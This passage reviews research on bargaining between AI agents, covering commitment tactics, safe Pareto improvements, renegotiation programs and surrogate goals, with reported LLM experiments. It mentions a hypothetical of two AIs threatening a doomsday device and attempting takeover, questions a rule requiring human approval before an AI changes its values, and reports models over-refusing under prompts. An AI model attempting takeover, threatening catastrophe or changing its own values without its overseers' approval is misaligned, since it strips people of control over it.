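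*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces an environment that enforces commitments, but for learning agents simpler than language models. Each agent proposes its own action, sees the other proposals and decides whether to commit. The commitments bind only if everyone agrees. To test Bob's tactic, researchers would have to let one side bind itself without the other's agreement.

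#### What the missing experiment could look like

Two language models could play out the running example, with software that enforces Bob's commitment. Alice could read its code and try out offers on it before answering. Researchers would then vary how his demand arose and what refusing paid, which would separate the possible reasons for refusing:

| Bob's situation | Alice follows present payoffs | Alice refuses from habit | Alice follows the best policy |
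|---|---|---|---|
| He calls 8 final but can still take less | Holds out | Refuses | Refuses |
| A random draw bound him to 8 | Accepts | Refuses | Accepts |
| He bound himself because he predicted she would accept | Accepts | Refuses | Refuses |
| The same, but refusing pays her 3 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |

A model that concedes from habit would accept in every row. The comparison between the second and third rows matters most, because Alice's immediate payoffs are the same in both and only the origin of Bob's demand differs.

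To test the third row, Bob must be able to predict Alice, which is easy to arrange with language models. His program could run copies of her model in the same situation and bind him only if more than 62.5% of them accepted. Researchers would count her earnings over all games, including those in which he stayed flexible and they split evenly.

Bob would need to run many copies. If he ran ten and committed to his demand when at least seven accepted, a model that accepted 60% of the time would face a firm demand in 38% of games. About 100 games per condition would usually be enough to tell a refusal rate of 40% from one of 60%. The researchers should vary the cover story and the order of the options, so that a model can't simply reproduce text about a famous game from its training data.

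To test self-modification, researchers could fine-tune Bob to prefer no deal to any share below 8, then check that he rejects such offers. Some Alices would get only Bob's claim that he had changed, others would get his training records, and others could question the versions of him from before and after the change. Differences in how often the Alices conceded would show which evidence convinces a language model.

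Finally, both models could choose at the same time whether to bind themselves to 8. Researchers could ask each model beforehand to predict the other's choice, then compare the rate of conflict with the 36% expected in equilibrium when both sides behave alike.

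## Making collisions cheaper without rewarding the tactic

If Alice refuses and Bob can't back down, they can still try to make the collision less damaging. Suppose conflict leaves each with −2, because they lose the stake and spend 2 units fighting over it. Both would rather walk away with 0. But the risk of losing those 2 units helps deter Bob from demanding 8, so making conflict less damaging could encourage the tactic.

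### Improvements that nobody has to bargain over

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) introduced a way to reduce such losses. A Pareto improvement makes at least one side better off and no side worse off. It is "safe" if this holds however the agents would otherwise have bargained. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider people who trust representatives to play a game skillfully for them, and ask whether these people can jointly change the instructions they give so that everyone is sure to do at least as well as before.

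For example, two countries that would otherwise fight over a territory could instead hold a lottery in which each country's chance of getting the territory equals its chance of winning the war. They would have to agree on those chances, but neither would need to accept that the other deserved anything. The Center on Long-Term Risk mentions single combat between champions as a historical precedent.

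An ordinary compromise is harder to agree on. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives the example of two drivers in a game of Chicken who each expect the other to swerve. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves looks like a loss to both. Similarly, if Alice and Bob each expect to get 8, an even split looks like a loss of 3 units to each. Either could also pretend to expect 8 to get better terms.

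Changing the collision payoff from −2 to 0 avoids this argument. An agent that expects to get its way loses nothing from the change, and one that expects a collision gains 2 units. Both can therefore accept the change even if they completely disagree about who should get what, provided it doesn't affect what they demand.

### Programs that renegotiate

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, show how agents could build such an improvement into the programs that bargain for them. A renegotiation program contains the program the agent would have used anyway, plus a fallback for when the demands collide:

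```
if the other program also renegotiates:
    work out what the two original programs would do
    if that is conflict, and both propose the same fallback:
        take the fallback
    otherwise:
        do what the original program would do
otherwise:
    do what the original program would do
```

Suppose Alice's original program accepts no less than 5 and Bob's original program demands 8. Each agent's program reads the other and finds that the original programs would fight and that both propose walking away as a fallback, so both agents get 0. If Bob's program has no such fallback, Alice's acts as her original one would have. If her original program would have accepted 2, the fallback isn't used and Bob gets his 8.

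The Center on Long-Term Risk gives a grimmer example of two AIs negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, and the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation programs, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then attempts a takeover and the second AI doesn't set off the device. The fallback only has to be better for both than what would otherwise have happened.

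If Alice simply promises to back down when demands clash, she has to decide what she will back down to. Promising to take whatever Bob leaves gives him a reason to demand more. If she instead promises to fall back to the share she considers fair, Bob's fallback has to match it. When she falls back to 5 and he falls back to 6, they collide again. This promise therefore helps only if they already agree on a fair split. Walking away with 0 each doesn't require that agreement, because it doesn't divide the stake.

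#### What the programs can guarantee

Both sides would prefer any division of the 10 units to −2, just as they would prefer walking away. If Alice's program proposes an even split as the fallback while Bob's proposes 2 and 8, the dispute is now over the fallback. Researchers call this the selection problem.

DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this problem by letting each program offer a set of fallback outcomes, which can depend on the other program. If the two sets overlap, a fixed rule picks a shared outcome where no other shared outcome is better for one side without being worse for the other.

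Alice can include every outcome that gives Bob 0, whether she gets nothing or all 10 units. Bob could have got 0 by giving in completely, so he has no reason to provoke a collision for one of these. Bob can include every outcome that gives Alice 0 for the same reason. The two sets overlap where both get 0.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, an agent never expects to do worse by adding such outcomes to its set. If both agents add them, each gets at least as much as it would from its least favourite efficient outcome, where "efficient" means that nobody can gain without someone else losing. In the running example, giving everything to one side is efficient, so each agent is guaranteed at least 0. This is 2 units better than the present conflict, but no improvement on the original example, where conflict already left both with 0.

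The guarantee can be worth more in other situations. Suppose two AI assistants must agree on one of three meeting times, or their owners don't meet and each gets 0. The first time is worth 3 to one owner and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. The first and second times are the efficient outcomes, and both give each owner at least 1. The guarantee is therefore 1 each, which the owners get by meeting at the third time. By default, each assistant might have insisted on its owner's favourite time, leaving both owners with 0.

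*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* gives the basic argument for including a fallback. The fallback makes both sides better off if bargaining fails and makes no difference if it succeeds. An agent therefore has no reason to leave it out, as long as including it doesn't change how the other side bargains.

#### Where the proof may not apply

The proof assumes that agents can read each other's programs exactly, know each other's payoffs, and choose to renegotiate when they expect the same payoff either way. *Promises Made, Promises Kept (2025)* studies safe Pareto improvements that use commitments others can check afterwards, which should be less demanding than reading a program in advance.

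The agents must also choose their programs independently. This leaves out the original form of Bob's tactic, in which Alice sees his commitment before she answers. It also leaves out agents that treat their own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. In unpublished work, the Center on Long-Term Risk has found that the core argument doesn't seem to need simultaneous choices, but the Center still has to check this more carefully.

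The most doubtful assumption is that nobody will treat Alice more harshly because she offers to renegotiate. She could try to ensure this by withdrawing the fallback from anyone who bargains harder because of it. However, the published method for sets of fallbacks doesn't include this condition, so Bob has little to lose by renegotiating aggressively. The Center thinks this is probably easy to fix but hasn't formally confirmed that the fix works.

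Bob might also avoid examining Alice's program closely, for fear that she could exploit what he learned. He could then base his demand on one crude fact, such as whether she uses a renegotiation program at all, so a carefully worded condition in her program wouldn't influence him.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal redirects a threat toward something harmless. Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* proposes giving an agent an extra, "meaningless" goal that others can threaten instead of what its owner cares about.

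Suppose Bob wants Alice to leave the local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking her business. The method then has four steps:

1. Alice's owner looks for something that would cost Bob as much as the advertisements but wouldn't hurt her, such as burning $100 of his own money.
2. The owner makes her agent care as much about preventing this as about preventing the advertisements, and lets Bob verify the change.
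3. Bob threatens to burn the money, because this is as likely to succeed as the original threat.
4. If the agent refuses and Bob carries out the threat, he loses $100 but her business is unharmed.

If the agent treats the two threats exactly alike, Bob has no reason to prefer the harmless one. The owner can fix this by making the agent care slightly more about the burned money. The owner could also make the agent less willing to yield to the original threat, but this could backfire if Bob doesn't notice the surrogate goal.

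This method doesn't require a view on fairness either. If Alice's owner tried to pay Bob to leave her alone, they would have to work out how much his threat was worth. With a surrogate goal, the agent can keep giving in exactly as often as before, whether that is always, never or half the time.

A surrogate goal requires the owner to match the costs of the two threats. Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. A surrogate goal also protects Alice only from harm Bob would do to her. In the running example, it could save her the 2 units she loses in the fight, but it couldn't give her any of the 10.

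#### Four ways to give a language model a surrogate goal

Oesterheld and colleagues tried this with language models in the experiments mentioned in the first section. In one of their 101 scenarios, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a listing in its directory. In the ordinary version it threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant, and in the surrogate version it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. A third version of each scenario contains a pointless threat, such as a threat to spend the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

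The models were GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Oesterheld and colleagues first had to adjust how the models responded to threats by default. Some seemed inclined never to give in, which would have made the test trivial, since they could refuse surrogate threats as well. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to real ones. Longer instructions, with examples of threats to give in to and threats to ignore, produced more varied and sensible behaviour. Oesterheld and colleagues then ran each scenario 20 times on each model to estimate how often it gave in.

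They compared four methods:

- A simple prompt explained surrogate goals and asked the model to adopt one.
- Fine-tuning trained GPT-3.5 to answer surrogate threats with the responses it should give to ordinary ones.
- A three-step method first asked the model whether the text contained a surrogate threat. If so, a second prompt asked it to rewrite the threat as an ordinary one, and a third asked for a response to the rewritten version.
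- A variant of the three-step method used a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The three-step method used a fresh conversation for each step, so the model that made the final decision was never shown the surrogate threat. If it had been, it might have been less likely to give in, because carrying out that threat would have hurt nobody.

| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Typical change in decisions that involved no threat |
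|---|---|---|
| Simple prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10 percentage points |
| Simple prompt with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The last column comes from 1,216 other scenarios, in which nobody was making a threat but the model could stop money from being burned. For example, a model with a surrogate goal shouldn't start campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. Fine-tuning changed these decisions more than the three-step method did, though both left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged.

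Other side effects came mostly from the simple prompt. It made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some standard tests of ability, apparently because the model refused more questions. It didn't hurt GPT-4's scores, but it made GPT-4 refuse far more often when asked about its opinions. The three-step method had little or no effect on the ability tests. Its main failure was with GPT-3.5, which refused to rewrite threats so often that it gave usable answers for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

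These results favour the three-step method, but the models only had to choose between giving in and refusing. A real target might respond to hostile advertisements by running its own, but it has no obvious equivalent response to a threat to burn money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract from a model with each kind of threat. This would also show whether a surrogate goal made the model easier to exploit.

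### When cheaper conflict makes both sides worse off

Making conflict less harmful to Bob weakens deterrence. By the earlier formula, demanding 8 is no better than asking for 5 once 30% of responders refuse if conflict leaves him with −2, but that threshold rises to 37.5% if conflict leaves him with 0. Suppose a third of responders refuse. With −2 from a refusal, Bob averages 4.7 units by demanding 8, so he does better by asking for 5. If a fallback raises −2 to 0, he averages 5.3 and the tactic becomes worthwhile.

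A graded refuser has to become stricter as well, because her limit for accepting a demand for 8 falls from 70% to 62.5%.

But Alice also loses less by refusing when conflict is less damaging. A refusal that fails to deter Bob now leaves her 2 units worse off than accepting 2 would, down from 4. Flat refusal is now worth adopting if Bob has more than a 40% chance of learning about it in time, down from 57%. A graded refuser averages 1.25 against a demand for 8, up from 0.8, even after tightening her policy. More responders may therefore be willing to refuse, which could make up for the higher threshold.

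A surrogate goal reduces Alice's loss but not Bob's. If her agent refuses and Bob burns 2 units instead of using them to attack her, she ends up with 0 and he still ends up with −2. He has as much to lose as before, so the threshold stays at 30%.

The effect is larger when both sides can bind themselves. In the Chicken game from the first section, each side either stays flexible or binds itself to 8 without seeing what the other does. The first and last rows below show the equilibrium in which both behave alike, and the middle row shows what would happen if they got the benefit of the fallback without changing their behaviour:

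| | How often each side binds itself | Chance of a collision | Average units for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A collision leaves each with −2 | 43% | 18% | 3.7 |
| A collision leaves each with 0, and behaviour stays the same | 43% | 18% | 4.1 |
| A collision leaves each with 0, and both adjust | 60% | 36% | 3.2 |

The improvement is "safe" only if both agents keep their original strategies, in which case each gains about 0.4 units. If they adjust, collisions become twice as common and both end up worse off than when conflict was more harmful.

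### The agent that opts out

An agent that foresees this may refuse to take part. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* raises the same objection to Yudkowsky's exchange of gradually worse offers. The objection matters most for an agent that is confident of getting its way and doesn't mind conflict much.

Suppose Bob demands 8 units, expects Alice to give in 80% of the time, and each would lose 2 units in a fight. He averages 6 units. If they rule out the fight and she behaves as before, he averages 6.4. But if she then gives in less than 75% of the time, he averages less than 6 and should opt out. The more confident he is that she will give in, the smaller the drop he can tolerate. If he expects her to give in 95% of the time, a drop of 1.25 percentage points would cancel his gain.

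In its 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk proposes two conditions that might reassure Bob. Participation independence means that Alice makes the same demands whether or not he takes part. Foreknowledge independence means that she makes the demands she would have made if she had known from the start that he wouldn't take part.

An agent can satisfy the first condition but not the second. Suppose Alice demands 60% whatever Bob does, because she expects most agents to accept the fallback. Her demand satisfies the first condition, but it violates the second if she would have demanded only 50% had she known that Bob would stay out. The Center hasn't settled whether the second condition is necessary.

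The Chicken example gives a reason to want both conditions. When the two sides choose at the same moment, neither can react to whether the other takes part, so they automatically satisfy the first condition. But both may expect the fallback to apply and so bind themselves more often, which leads to the result in the last row of the table. The second condition would keep them at 43%, because that is how often each would bind itself if it knew that a collision would leave it with −2.

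The Center suggests that surrogate goals might make such promises easier to verify, since Bob would only need to check that Alice had changed her agent's goals and handed the negotiation over to it completely. If Alice sets the demands before giving the agent its surrogate goal, she has a reason to set them too high, because she knows that surrogate threats can't hurt her. An agent that already has the surrogate goal sets its demands while caring about the threats it may face.

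Agents can also rule out these methods by accident. If Bob rewrites himself to fight anyone who refuses him, with no exception for renegotiation, he can't add one later. A developer's rule that an AI may not change its values without human approval sounds sensible, but it would prevent the AI from adopting a surrogate goal if a war between AIs had killed everyone who could approve the change.

### Keeping the penalty without wasting the stake

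Sauerberg and Oesterheld try to avoid changing anyone's incentives by improving every outcome in proportion. In one of their versions of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 5. If both swerve, each gets 3. One driver can also concede completely, which is never worth doing in the ordinary game. But if the drivers agree in advance to use that move in some cases, with payments between them, they can move every payoff halfway toward 5. A crash then gives each −2, a lone swerver gets 3, and two swervers get 4 each.

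Both before and after the change, holding course is worthwhile only if the chance that the other driver will do the same is below 1 in 6, so the drivers have no reason to become bolder.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested related methods on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine moves per player. Allowing payments made the methods work much more often and increased the gains, but payments also tended to make it harder for players to agree on which improvement to use.

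Alice and Bob can't use the same trick, because every peaceful split already uses all 10 units. To raise the collision payoff from −2 to 0 without changing their incentives or reducing what the winner gets, they would have to give each side 5.6 in an even split, for a total of 11.2.

Before bargaining, the agents could instead sell an outsider a contract that pays out only if their demands collide. If they do collide, the agents don't fight but give the outsider the whole stake and 2 units each, so each ends up with −2, just as if they had fought. They keep the money from the sale whatever happens, so it doesn't affect what they should demand, and the deterrence threshold stays at 30%.

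The contract pays 14 units after a collision. If the outsider expects collisions 18% of the time, as in the first row of the table, the contract is worth about 2.6 units. Alice and Bob each get half of this, which raises their average from 3.7 to 5, which is what they would get by always splitting the stake evenly. They still bind themselves as often as before.

This works only if neither Alice nor Bob has committed to anything before the sale. Otherwise, Bob could bind himself to 8 first, making a collision more likely and the contract more valuable. The outsider would profit from a collision, so they must have no influence over the bargaining. Alice and Bob also shouldn't learn the price until the bargaining is over, since they could infer from it how likely the outsider thought a collision was.

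If nobody will buy the contract, two pairs of agents with separate disputes can swap contracts, so that each pair receives what the other would have wasted. But some stakes may be impossible to hand over to an outsider. If Alice and Bob are fighting over control of a critical computer system, they may both prefer a damaging conflict to giving an outsider control.
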